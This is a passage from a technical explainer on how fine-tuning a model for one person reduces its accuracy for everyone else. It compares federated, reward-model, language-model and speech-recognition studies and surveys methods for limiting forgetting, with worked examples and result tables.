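The first phase helps because the gradient that reaches the features is proportional to the remaining error. In the two-layer model, if last-layer training has closed a fraction α of the gap to the person's correct answer, the next step's change to the common features is multiplied by 1 − α. With Ana's step size of 0.1, ten steps on the last layer close 65% of the gap. If the last layer trains until no error is left, the features don't move.

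Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues present a theorem that this method is better for other people, but the two-layer model doesn't prove it. Training Ana's last layer to the end gives 2a + b, which has no error for her but a mean squared error of 2 for Ben, worse than his 1.25 after one step of plain fine-tuning. The proof reaches the opposite ordering because it omits Ben's private feature from his error in the last-layer-first case. With that term restored, the theorem holds only if the plain step is so large that it overshoots Ana's correct answer. If both methods end at 2a + b, Ben's error is the same. The methods differ in the second output, which plain fine-tuning corrupts and last-layer training leaves unchanged.

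The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues trained a shared model by federated averaging for 100 rounds. Each client (a participant with its own data) then fine-tuned a copy of the final model for 15 epochs on its own images. The researchers tested each copy on the client's own test images and on those of all the other clients, and ran the whole experiment three times.

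The clients in these experiments are sources or types of image, not people. In Digit5, five clients hold digits from different collections, such as scanned handwriting and computer-generated numerals. DomainNet has six clients, each with one style of picture, such as sketches or photographs. CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C have 50 clients, each with one kind of image damage, such as blur or noise. CheXpert (chest X-rays, two clients) and CelebA (celebrity portraits, four clients) are divided so that the correlation between the correct label and an irrelevant attribute, such as sex, differs from client to client.

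| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning: own | Plain fine-tuning: general | Last layer first: own | Last layer first: general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit5 | 91.17% | 67.87% | 91.20% | 82.78% |
| DomainNet | 64.90% | 42.48% | 68.50% | 57.52% |
| CIFAR10-C | 54.50% | 44.16% | 63.55% | 55.35% |
| CIFAR100-C | 20.05% | 14.45% | 32.60% | 25.44% |
| CelebA | 90.55% | 73.76% | 93.24% | 83.32% |
| CheXpert | 76.18% | 76.25% | 77.64% | 77.54% |

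The comparison is clearest on Digit5, where training the last layer first gives general accuracy 15 points higher than plain fine-tuning, and own accuracy is the same to within 0.03 points. On DomainNet, general accuracy is again 15 points higher when the last layer trains first, and own accuracy is higher too. Training the last layer first matched or beat plain fine-tuning on both scores in all six datasets.

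On the damaged photos, plain fine-tuning also gave the client much lower accuracy on its own data, which suggests that it harmed features the client needed. Part of the problem may be the step size of 0.001, which was a hundred times larger than the one Silva and colleagues used for handwritten formulas, although general accuracy still fell with smaller steps.

Another possible explanation is that plain fine-tuning fits the client's training images more tightly in 15 epochs, and this tighter fit lowers general accuracy. To check this, Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues repeated the Digit5 comparison with the training loss held near 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0, reversing the direction of the steps whenever the loss fell below the chosen level. At every level, general accuracy was higher when the last layer had trained first, so a difference in training loss can't explain the gap.

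They also measured the average distance between an image's features before and after fine-tuning. On DomainNet, larger distances went with larger drops in general accuracy, and plain fine-tuning moved the features further. This is a correlation, but together with the equal-loss comparison it is convincing evidence that feature movement partly explains the drops.

The size of the loss is unknown because their tables don't include the shared model's accuracy before fine-tuning. A general accuracy of 82.78% on Digit5 could mean that the copies lost almost nothing, or that they lost ten points and plain fine-tuning lost 25 points.

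Lin and colleagues measured models before and after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 categories, they tested two published methods with 20 simulated users. One method fine-tuned both the features and the classifier (the final part that picks an answer), and the other adapted only the classifier. Accuracy on a user's own data rose by 7.1 to 13.4 points, and general accuracy fell by 7.0 to 13.2 points. General accuracy fell even with the method that adapted only the classifier, so changes to the features can't be the only cause.

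Fine-tuning on a real person's data also lowers general accuracy in cases where feature movement is the more likely cause. In the activity study by Peretti and colleagues, everyone had recorded all eight activities, so no one's data was missing a category, but fine-tuning still lowered general accuracy. Differences in how people move probably explain most of that loss.

### When the last layer causes the loss

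Label shift harms the last layer directly. Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for ship. With the standard classification loss, the gradient on each category's score is its probability, minus 1 for the correct category. The gradients are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the next step raises the cat score and lowers the other two. A user with no ship photos supplies many examples that lower the ship score and none that raise it. After enough steps the network rarely predicts "ship", even if its features still distinguish ships from other categories.

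Training the last layer first can't prevent this, because it happens during that first phase. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues divided photos in ten categories among 20 clients so that each client held mostly a few categories. Plain fine-tuning gave an own accuracy of 87.20% and a general accuracy of 16.67%. Training the last layer first gave 90.15% and 17.73%. The three other fine-tuning methods also had general accuracies of around 17%. All five methods produced models that do well on their owners' categories and almost never recognise anything else.

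Under rule shift, people's correct answers conflict, so some loss of accuracy for others is unavoidable. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues simulated this on Digit5 by swapping some digit labels differently for each client, so that one client's "one" might be another's "two". Swapping a larger share of the labels made the clients' rules conflict more.

| Labels swapped | Plain fine-tuning: own | Plain fine-tuning: general | Last layer first: own | Last layer first: general |
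| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 91.32% | 68.76% | 91.23% | 83.08% |
| 30% | 91.12% | 55.18% | 89.20% | 72.75% |
| 40% | 90.84% | 53.70% | 90.02% | 69.89% |
| 50% | 91.88% | 56.17% | 90.87% | 72.32% |

General accuracy fell sharply between 20% and 30% and then roughly levelled off. Training the last layer first kept general accuracy 14 to 18 points higher than plain fine-tuning did throughout, but it now slightly lowered own accuracy. At 30%, general accuracy was 17.57 points higher and own accuracy 1.92 points lower, so plain fine-tuning is preferable only if own accuracy gets more than 90% of the weight.

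Plain fine-tuning produced no trade-off on CheXpert. The copies scored 76.18% on their own client's X-rays and 76.25% on the other client's, so a copy tuned to one group of patients evidently worked just as well for the other. CelebA was divided the same way, but plain fine-tuning left a gap of 17 points there between own and general accuracy. The way a dataset is divided is therefore a poor guide to whether a trade-off will appear, and researchers have to measure both scores to find out.

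### Language models that learn one user's preferences

With language models, a developer can also test whether a personal copy still does the unrelated things the original could do. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on reward models in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is, and developers use these scores to train chatbots towards the responses people prefer.

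Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each user on that user's choices between pairs of responses. Own accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the copy scores the user's preferred response higher. They measured general accuracy on RewardBench, a public test with sections on safety, reasoning and chat quality.

The experiments used three datasets that differ greatly in how much the users disagree. TL;DR contains human annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and only the five annotators who had contributed the most were kept. The users in the other two datasets are simulated. Those in Personal-LLM are eight existing reward models, and those in P-SOUPS are combinations of opposing tastes, for example in style and level of expertise.

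Dong and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of response pairs on which any user differs from the others, and as the share on which at least 30% of users differ from the majority. They also calculated how often each user agrees with the majority vote.

| Dataset | Users | Any disagreement | At least 30% differ from majority | Each user's agreement with majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
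| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

Before fine-tuning, the reward model scored 92% on safety, 84% on reasoning and 96% on chat. The next table compares the personal copies with a pooled model, which Dong and colleagues fine-tuned on all the users' choices without labels showing who made them.

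| Dataset | Model | Own accuracy (before → after) | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR | One copy per user | 65% → 65% | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| TL;DR | Pooled | 65% → 63% | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| Personal-LLM | One copy per user | 62% → 77% | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| Personal-LLM | Pooled | 62% → 73% | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| P-SOUPS | One copy per user | 51% → 66% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
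| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 51% → 49% | 70% | 58% | 65% |

Dong and colleagues call the decline in general ability the "personalization tax" and report that it reaches 20% on safety and reasoning tests. In their table, however, the 20-point drop is in chat quality on P-SOUPS, where safety fell by 10 points and reasoning by 7. On Personal-LLM, the declines were 1 to 4 points. On TL;DR, where users mostly agreed with one another, the fine-tuned copies neither gained accuracy for their own users nor lost general accuracy.

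The pooled model lost more points than the personal copies on every dataset, so "personalization tax" is not quite the right name. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model lost 22 points on safety, 26 on reasoning and 31 on chat while learning nothing useful about the users. This suggests that the declines come from fine-tuning on new data without the old data, regardless of who produced the new data. Contradictory preferences may increase the decline. If one user prefers the longer response and another prefers the shorter one, the training loss stays high for a model that can't tell the users apart, so the gradients stay large and keep changing the weights being trained. Both kinds of model were trained with LoRA adapters, which keep the original weights fixed, and their scores still fell.

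One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. Dong and colleagues class anyone below 50% as a minority user. The shared model predicted this user's choices 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the copy fine-tuned for this user predicted them 71% of the time. A copy that matched the user perfectly would contradict the majority on about two-thirds of pairs. Dong and colleagues didn't test the copies on other users' choices, but when one person's preferences differ this much from the majority's, improving accuracy for that person has to reduce it for the rest.

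Of the datasets, only TL;DR comes from real people, and it showed no appreciable loss of accuracy for everyone else. Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, whereas Dong and colleagues estimate that the consistency of human choices probably doesn't exceed 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their results show that strong, consistent disagreement can accompany forgetting in a language model, but not how much a copy would forget when learning from a real person.

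### How forgetting varies with training and model size

Average scores can hide forgetting. A language model may answer 80% of a test's questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, even though it now gets wrong a tenth of the questions that it used to get right, and gets right another tenth that it used to get wrong. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question, counting a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards.

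They also corrected for guessing, assuming one lucky guess for every three wrong ones on a four-option test. At 80% accuracy, about 6.7% of all answers are then lucky. If accuracy stays at 80%, a fifth of those, or about 1.3% of all questions, will turn wrong by chance. Subtracting this reduces raw forgetting of 10% to 8.7%.

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and the type of training made a clear difference:

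- Further training on large amounts of code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting across all subjects, and the models gained little outside the specialty. The mathematics models forgot more than the others.
- Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused the most forgetting in questions about culture and general knowledge. The models gained in mathematics.
- Training an instruction-tuned model on a small set of worked reasoning examples caused little forgetting and brought little gain.
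- Training on a large set of reasoning examples gave mixed results. Models trained on a broad mix of subjects forgot less than models trained only on code.

A model may still have some of the knowledge it appears to have forgotten. Harmon and colleagues required answers in a fixed format, and when they read individual responses, they found that some models had stopped following it. Some models trained on code answered with a number where the test asked for a letter, or wrapped the answer in a Python program. A user of such a model would still get a worse result, but a clearer prompt might recover the answer. Similarly, after label shift, the last layer of an image classifier can fail to predict categories that the features still distinguish.

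Larger models generally forgot less, most clearly after specialised training, instruction tuning and training on small reasoning sets. After training on large reasoning sets, no single factor, including size, reliably explained the results. Earlier studies found conflicting effects of size. Harmon and colleagues cite a study by Yun Luo and colleagues in which forgetting grew with model size when models learned a sequence of tasks, with a drop of about 10% on a broad knowledge test. Harmon and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the gap between research on task sequences and how developers train language models.

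None of these models was trained on one person's data. The closest case is fine-tuning on the small reasoning sets, where a few passes over little data left the models' earlier knowledge largely intact. The image networks in the federated experiments forgot much more, but they were far smaller, and each copy made 15 passes over its client's images.

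## Ways to limit forgetting during fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning computes the loss only on one person's data, so a developer who wants to preserve accuracy for everyone else has to limit how far the weights move or add something to the training that represents other people. Either approach has a drawback, usually lower accuracy for that person, more computing time or the need for general data.

The methods are easy to compare on a model with a single weight, w. Suppose the shared model has w = 0, which is best for everyone else, while w = 1 is best for the person. Let the loss on the person's data be (1 − w)² and the loss on everyone else's data be w². As fine-tuning moves w from 0 to 1, the person's loss falls from 1 to 0 and everyone else's rises from 0 to 1.

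### Fewer and smaller steps

With a step size of 0.1, each training step on the person's data closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After three steps w is 0.49, so own loss is 0.26 and general loss is 0.24. After ten steps w is 0.89, own loss is 0.01 and general loss is 0.80. The last seven steps lower own loss by 0.25 and raise general loss by 0.56.

Stopping early saves computing time, but the developer has to know when to stop. Testing on held-back examples from the person only detects overfitting, and accuracy on them can keep improving long after the model has begun to get worse for others. The developer therefore needs to test on some general data as well.

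In the one-weight model, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps gives almost the same path. In real networks, large steps cause more forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained language models with 6 million weights on English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. The models fine-tuned with lower learning rates (step sizes) forgot less English. Once the rate was low enough, lowering it further didn't reduce forgetting and only increased the number of steps in proportion.

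Spanish stands in for personal data in this experiment. Most recent work on forgetting also uses a language, subject or task instead of one person's data, so the results apply only roughly to personal copies of a model.

### Freezing layers

A developer can also freeze some layers, so that fine-tuning leaves their weights unchanged. This saves computing time and memory but limits what the network can learn about the person. *Personalization of End-to-end Speech Recognition On Mobile Devices For Named Entities* (2019) adapted a speech recogniser to individual speakers and tested it on speech containing many names. With real recordings, training the whole network gave the lowest word error rate, 50.4%. When only part of the network was trained, training the decoder, which produces the text, worked better than training the encoder, which processes the sound, although the decoder has about a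 fifth as many weights.

The ranking changed with computer-generated speech. Updating only the language component gave the best result, 61.8%, because the other layers overfitted the artificial voice. Freezing is therefore most useful when the training examples differ from the data the person will produce.

Freezing a moderate share of the network may do little for general accuracy. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in BERT, a language model for understanding text, forgetting dropped sharply only after about 95% of the weights were frozen. Freezing also can't prevent the harm from label shift, because that harm occurs in the last layer. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues trained the last layer first in their experiments, which amounts to temporarily freezing the rest of the network.

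### Penalising distance from the shared weights

Another option is to let every weight move but charge for the distance. The training then minimises

own loss + (μ/2) × |w − w₀|²,

where w₀ stands for the shared weights and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In *STORM* (2026), researchers used a penalty of this kind, called L2-SP, to fine-tune a network that predicts how strongly molecules bind to a target.

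In the one-weight model, w₀ is 0. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so 2 × (w − 1) + μ × w = 0, which gives w = 2/(2 + μ).

| Penalty strength (μ) | Final weight (w) | Own loss | General loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

A light penalty reduces general loss by much more than it increases own loss. Raising μ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.04 to own loss and removes 0.36 from general loss, while raising it from 2 to 8 adds 0.39 and removes only 0.21. With α again as the weight on own performance, the best final weight in this model is w = α, so the best penalty is μ = 2 × (1 − α)/α. For α = 0.8, that is 0.5.

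The penalty adds little computing time and requires only a stored copy of the shared weights. Finding a good μ takes more work. *Gradient-based Fine-Tuning through Pre-trained Model Regularization* (2025) reports a different best strength for each of its image datasets. The penalty also improved accuracy on the new data only slightly, from an average of 91.10% to 91.25%. *STORM* chose μ and the number of steps using held-back parts of the new data, then retrained from the shared weights on all of it. This makes good use of scarce data, but it optimises only accuracy on the new data.

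Weight decay, a default setting in many training programs, resembles a penalty that pulls each weight towards its value in the shared network, but it pulls every weight towards zero instead. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026), a study of networks that predict the forces between atoms, therefore recommends turning it off during fine-tuning.

The main weakness of a distance penalty is that the distance between weights poorly predicts how much the outputs change. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained a small network to recognise clothes, then to tell odd digits from even ones, and its accuracy on clothes fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. They tried twelve ways of changing the optimiser or restricting how the weights moved, including a distance penalty. Even with the best of them, accuracy on clothes was only about 48 to 54%.

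### Protecting important weights more

Changing some weights raises the loss for everyone else more than changing others. Suppose the model has two weights, u and v, both 0 in the shared model, and the person's ideal value for each is 1. The person's loss is (1 − u)² + (1 − v)², and the loss for everyone else is 9u² + v², so moving u raises everyone else's loss nine times as much as moving v by the same distance.

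A plain distance penalty with μ of about 2.5 leaves both weights, u and v, at 0.44, with an own loss of 0.63 and a general loss of 1.94. Changing the penalty to (μ/2) × (9u² + v²) and setting μ to 2/3 gives u = 0.25 and v = 0.75. Own loss is still 0.63, but general loss falls to 1.13. The person gets the same benefit with 42% less harm to everyone else, because most of the movement is in v, the weight that others depend on less.

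James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) for neural networks in 2017. EWC limits forgetting by penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for the old data. It estimates each weight's importance from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on the old data respond to small changes in that weight. This estimate requires some of the old data or a good substitute.

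EWC's estimate describes the network at the shared weights, so it becomes outdated as training moves away from them. Kumar and colleagues found that within about 120 steps, real 600-step training runs had left the region where the approximation holds. In one case, a model trained with EWC fell from 64.4% to 3.8% on questions about documents.

### Penalising changes in the outputs

A developer can instead penalise the thing that matters to users, which is a change in the model's answers. The total becomes

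own loss + β × D(shared outputs, new outputs),

where β sets the strength and D compares the two models on a set of reference inputs. The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities separate. Kumar and colleagues prove that close to the shared weights this penalty is nearly the same as EWC. Further away they differ, because the output penalty compares the models afresh at every step.

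The choice of reference inputs is important. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, fine-tuned five language models on mathematics by several methods and measured how much their predictions changed. Forgetting was more consistently associated with changes on general tasks than with changes on the mathematics itself. A penalty computed only on inputs resembling the training data may therefore miss much of the forgetting.

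Kumar and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images, on one narrow task at a time by rewarding correct answers. The table gives results for the 2-billion-weight version after training on questions about medical images. The model in the KL row was trained with a slightly different algorithm from the others.

| Method | Medical questions (new task) | Counting objects | Questions about documents |
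| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 49.4% | 82.5% | 68.6% |
| No protection | 99.0% | 58.5% | 34.4% |
| EWC | 84.5% | 84.3% | 68.5% |
| KL penalty on medical prompts | 99.2% | 74.8% | 43.9% |
| Output penalty on varied real examples | 96.2% | 83.7% | 69.1% |
| Output penalty on random text | 98.5% | 87.2% | 70.9% |

EWC preserved the old abilities here but lost over 14 points on the new task. With the KL penalty on medical prompts, accuracy on documents fell by almost 25 points. Penalties on broader inputs kept nearly all of the gain and avoided the large losses.

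The reference inputs that worked best here were 1,280 sequences of random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). The shared model's predictions for these sequences still reflect much of how it computes, so keeping them steady also preserves much of its other behavior. Kumar and colleagues also replaced KL with a measure that treats a switch between related tokens as a smaller change than a switch between unrelated ones. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the largest relative drop on any general test was between 0.1% and 9.1%. The penalty made each training step take about 11% longer.

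According to Kumar and colleagues' analysis, random reference inputs prevent accidental damage to unrelated abilities, but protecting abilities close to the new task requires relevant examples. Reading other people's handwriting is very similar to reading one person's, so a developer who wants to keep a recogniser accurate for other writers should probably use those writers' handwriting as reference inputs.

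### Anchoring a language model to its earlier answers

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) designed an output penalty specifically for personalised language models. Their method, Base-Anchored Preference Optimization (BAPO), builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the one the user prefers more probable relative to the other. DPO already has a constraint that keeps the model near its starting point, but it covers only the two responses in each pair. Lee and colleagues found that DPO also made the model less likely to give its original answer to the same prompt, which they call the base response.

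BAPO adds a penalty for this:

DPO loss + 5 × max(0, log p₀(b) − log p(b)),

where b is the base response, p₀(b) is its probability under the original model and p(b) its probability under the personal copy. The penalty is zero if the copy is at least as likely as the original to give that response.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, on six style preferences, such as concise or friendly answers. The preferences come from the P-SOUPS data, which Dong and colleagues also used. Own accuracy again comes from new pairs of responses. The other columns show scores on general tests, and all the fine-tuned scores are averages over the six preferences.

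| Model | Own accuracy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | – | 84.7% | 89.7% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 93.2% | 81.4% | 87.9% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| BAPO | 97.8% | 84.0% | 87.9% | 80.6% | 81.0% |

BAPO improved own accuracy and most of the general scores, but not harmlessness. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain in own accuracy to the model's stability. When the base response keeps its probability, training can raise the probability of the preferred response further. Most of the differences in general scores are no larger than the variation between preferences, so the evidence for better retention is weaker than it appears from the averages. With the smaller Gemma-2B, BAPO and DPO both reached 95.4% own accuracy, and their combined scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty fell from 67.4% to 64.2% and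 63.9% respectively.

The extra computation is modest because a developer can generate the base responses once and store them. But anchoring works against a user who wants something the original model avoids. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jokes that may be harmful, while the base response is harmless. Anchoring also preserves any bias in the original model.

### Replay

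Replay mixes general examples into the fine-tuning batches, so the loss rises if the model gets worse for other people. It does this only during the short final stage of training, not from the start.

Including a small share of the earlier training data in later fine-tuning can be enough to limit forgetting. *Forget About It* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on mathematics and then on either law or computer code. The model lost almost all its gains in mathematics during the second stage, but it kept its mathematical ability when mathematics made up 5 or 10% of the second-stage data.

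Replay can even help a model learn the new data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained language models with 150 million weights on general web text, then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. The best share of replay lowered the loss on the new material as much as training on up to 1.87 times more of it would have. For code, which differs most from the web text, the figure was only 1.09. They also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to navigate websites, and replay raised its accuracy from 32.9% by up to 4.5%. They measured performance only on the new tasks, not general accuracy.

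Kotha and Liang suggest that plain fine-tuning overfits a small dataset and that replay reduces this overfitting. They illustrated this with a linear regression model that first learns a general pattern and then a correction for the new data. Replay reduced the error on the new data, but a well-chosen penalty on the size of the correction, which is equivalent to the distance penalty, reduced it more. In real language models, ordinary weight decay did not work as well as replay, but it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their original values, so this result does not test the distance penalty.

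Replay lengthens training. If half the steps use general data, covering the same personal data takes twice as many steps. A larger problem is that the device or developer may not have the general data. Language models can get around this by generating their own general data. Marek and colleagues gave a chatbot with about a billion weights only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its original training data.

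They then fine-tuned the chatbot on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured general accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Plain fine-tuning improved its Verilog but lowered its general accuracy. Adding a KL penalty on the self-written text almost eliminated this drop, and applying the penalty to text from another model's training data worked equally well. Training the chatbot to predict that borrowed text in the ordinary way caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues think this is because the ordinary loss teaches the model a new kind of text, while the KL penalty only pushes it to keep its existing predictions.

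This method doesn't work for a handwriting recogniser, which reads images but can't generate them. Someone has to supply stored handwriting, artificial images or other reference inputs instead.

Replay helps a network retain what the replayed examples cover, but the network may still forget other things. *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes a network that predicts forces between atoms. Its weights changed a lot during fine-tuning with replay, and it then gave wrong results for some materials outside its training data that the original network had handled correctly. Advice on learning rates also varies. Marek and colleagues found that replay allowed high rates without much forgetting, whereas *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* reports that replay needed a much lower rate and that higher ones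 worsened both scores.

### Averaging the shared and personal weights

A developer can also fine-tune without restrictions and then pull the result back:

final weights = γ × personal weights + (1 − γ) × shared weights.

The weights of the shared model and the personal copy can be averaged, with a fraction γ from the personal copy, so that γ = 0 gives the shared model and γ = 1 the personal copy. In the one-weight model, w = γ, so own loss is (1 − γ)² and general loss is γ². Varying γ gives the same curve as the distance penalty, with γ = 0.5 matching μ = 2. A single fine-tuning run is enough for the whole curve. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022), in *Weight Averaging*, found that a simple average of an old and an adapted speech recogniser performed well on both old and new tasks.

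Networks don't always follow such a smooth curve. Kumar and colleagues averaged Qwen3-VL with a copy trained to find routes on a grid. The last column below is the mean of their ten general tests.

| γ | Navigation (new task) | Counting objects | Questions about photos | Mean of general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.5% | 82.5% | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.3 | 20.0% | 81.5% | 52.8% | 54.1% |
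| 0.4 | 19.9% | 82.1% | 51.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.5 | 55.3% | 78.6% | 38.3% | 53.5% |
| 0.6 | 71.5% | 74.1% | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| 0.7 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 58.2% | 53.7% |
| 0.8 | 65.6% | 72.5% | 59.1% | 53.8% |
| 0.9 | 64.7% | 71.1% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Navigation, the new task, hardly improved until γ reached 0.5 and was best at 0.6, so moving the weights partway back toward their original values improved even that task. Accuracy on photos dropped by 20 points at γ = 0.5 and recovered at 0.6. The mean stayed between 53.0% and 54.1%, so this drop isn't visible in it. A developer who averages weights should test several values of γ and measure several abilities separately.

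γ can also differ from person to person. *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) sets it by how much data a client has, from 0.1 for clients with little data to 0.9 for those with more than ten times the average. This follows the same logic as the formula for the best weight in the wristband example, although it ignores how unusual the client is. Alternatively, each client can choose γ by testing on its own held-back examples, as in *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026). The researchers reserved 20% of each client's data for this, and warn that a small reserved set makes the choice noisy.

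Some developers average the current weights with the shared weights after every training step instead of once at the end. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Enhancement via Domain Invariant Embedding Transformation* (2025) does this with a network that removes noise from speech. Each average moves the weights a fixed fraction of the way back to their shared values, which is almost exactly what a distance penalty does in each step. With a step size of 0.1, moving 10% of the way back corresponds to μ = 1. In the one-weight model, averaging then settles at w = 0.64 and the penalty at w = 0.67.

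### A speech recogniser with an artificial copy of the speaker's voice

Gu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Decoupled Functionally Invariant Path with Synthetic Personal Data for Personalized ASR*, combined several of these methods to adapt a Mandarin speech recogniser to individual speakers. They started from a shared model trained on KeSpeech, which contains 895 hours of Mandarin and its dialects. They had only ten minutes of real speech from each of six people with Sichuan or Zhengzhou accents, so they used a speech generator to produce almost 100 hours of artificial speech per person, imitating each speaker reading new sentences. Because the generator sometimes mispronounced words or used the wrong rhythm, the recogniser had to learn from the artificial speech without losing what it had learned from the real recordings or getting worse for other speakers.

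Gu and colleagues first trained an adapter on the ten minutes of real data. They then carried out two stages, each with an output penalty of strength β = 0.01.

- The adapter trained on the artificial speech. Its loss was the error on that speech plus β times the KL divergence between its old and new outputs on the real recordings.
- The shared weights trained on general data with the adapter fixed. The loss was the error on general speech plus β times the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the speaker's real recordings.

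The second stage trains on other people's data while preserving accuracy for the individual, which is the reverse of the usual approach. A gate also compares each new recording with the target speaker's voice and reduces the adapter's influence when the voices don't match.

Gu and colleagues report character error rates, the usual measure for Mandarin. They tested on twenty minutes of speech from each target speaker and used the KeSpeech test set to represent everyone else.

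| Method | Error for target speakers | Error for other speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 19.06% | 12.69% |
| Plain fine-tuning, real speech only | 17.82% | 13.14% |
| Plain fine-tuning, real and artificial speech | 13.79% | 20.81% |
| Fine-tuning with one output penalty on general speech | 14.17% | 13.93% |
| After the adapter stage | 13.30% | 20.28% |
| After both stages | 13.46% | 13.16% |

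Adding artificial speech to plain fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy for the target speaker but raised the error for others by about 8 points. Adding one output penalty on general speech removed most of that increase but raised the target speaker's error by 0.38 points. The two-stage method was more accurate than plain fine-tuning for both the target speaker and others. Its last stage raised the target speaker's error by only 0.16 points and lowered the error for others by 7.12 points, to 0.47 points above that of the shared model.

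Part of the gain came from using the speaker's own voice. For one person, adding artificial speech in their own voice lowered the error from 19.67% to 17.89%, while the same sentences in four other people's voices gave errors between 18.48% and 19.85%. For some speakers, 100 hours of artificial speech worked no better than 50, possibly because ten minutes of real speech didn't capture enough of their voice for the generator to imitate.

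The method took 15,500 training steps, compared with 39,900 for plain fine-tuning on the same speech. It still needs general recordings, a good speech generator and many hours of generated audio. Gu and colleagues count 1.9 million extra weights per speaker, which is the size of the adapter. But the last stage also changes the shared weights to suit that adapter, so each speaker would need a full copy of the network unless one retrained network can serve several speakers.

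### Choosing a point on the curve or moving the curve

In the one-weight model, early stopping, a distance penalty and weight averaging all give the same tradeoff curve, on which the square roots of the person's loss and everyone else's loss add up to 1. Changing the number of steps, μ or γ only moves the result along this curve. With two weights, the importance-weighted penalty achieved a better tradeoff, with the same loss for the person and less harm to others.

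Testing whether a method improves the trade-off between accuracy for the person and accuracy for everyone else requires comparing models that perform equally well on the person's data. Comparing only general accuracy would favour a method that learns almost nothing about the person. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares different starting models at equal performance. It fine-tunes each one in many ways, sets a loss on the new data that all of them can reach, and compares their loss on the old data at that level.

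Some of the results above meet the stricter standard of improving both scores. On the navigation task, the best average of weights reached 71.5%, with 74.1% on counting, while the output penalty on random text reached 87.0% and 79.6%. Gu and colleagues' two-stage method also improved both scores compared with plain fine-tuning. The output penalty and the two-stage method used additional information, either about how the shared model behaves or about the speaker, whereas averaging uses only the two sets of weights.

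The network also needs spare capacity to learn without forgetting. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Spanish, using a KL penalty to preserve their English. One had trained on about 20 tokens per weight and improved its Spanish without losing English. The other had trained on about 17,000 tokens per weight and had little spare capacity. Whenever its Spanish improved, its English got worse, and the strength of the penalty only determined by how much. Under rule shift, the network still loses some accuracy for other people, however much spare capacity it has.

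## One person's data first, throughout or last: a handwriting experiment

The methods above all start from a network already trained on general data. A developer training from scratch can instead start with the person's data or spread it throughout training. Schneider and Vlachos (2019), in *Personalization of Deep Learning*, used handwritten digits to compare these orders with ordinary fine-tuning, and reported accuracy on both the person's data and general data. A peer-reviewed version with the same title (2020) appeared in the proceedings of a data science conference. The study is early and small, and later experiments have tested parts of it, sometimes with different results.

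### The three orders

Schneider and Vlachos filled each batch of 128 images entirely from the person's data or entirely from general data, and varied when the personal batches came:

- Person first: the network trains for 40 or 400 steps on the person's images, then only on general data.
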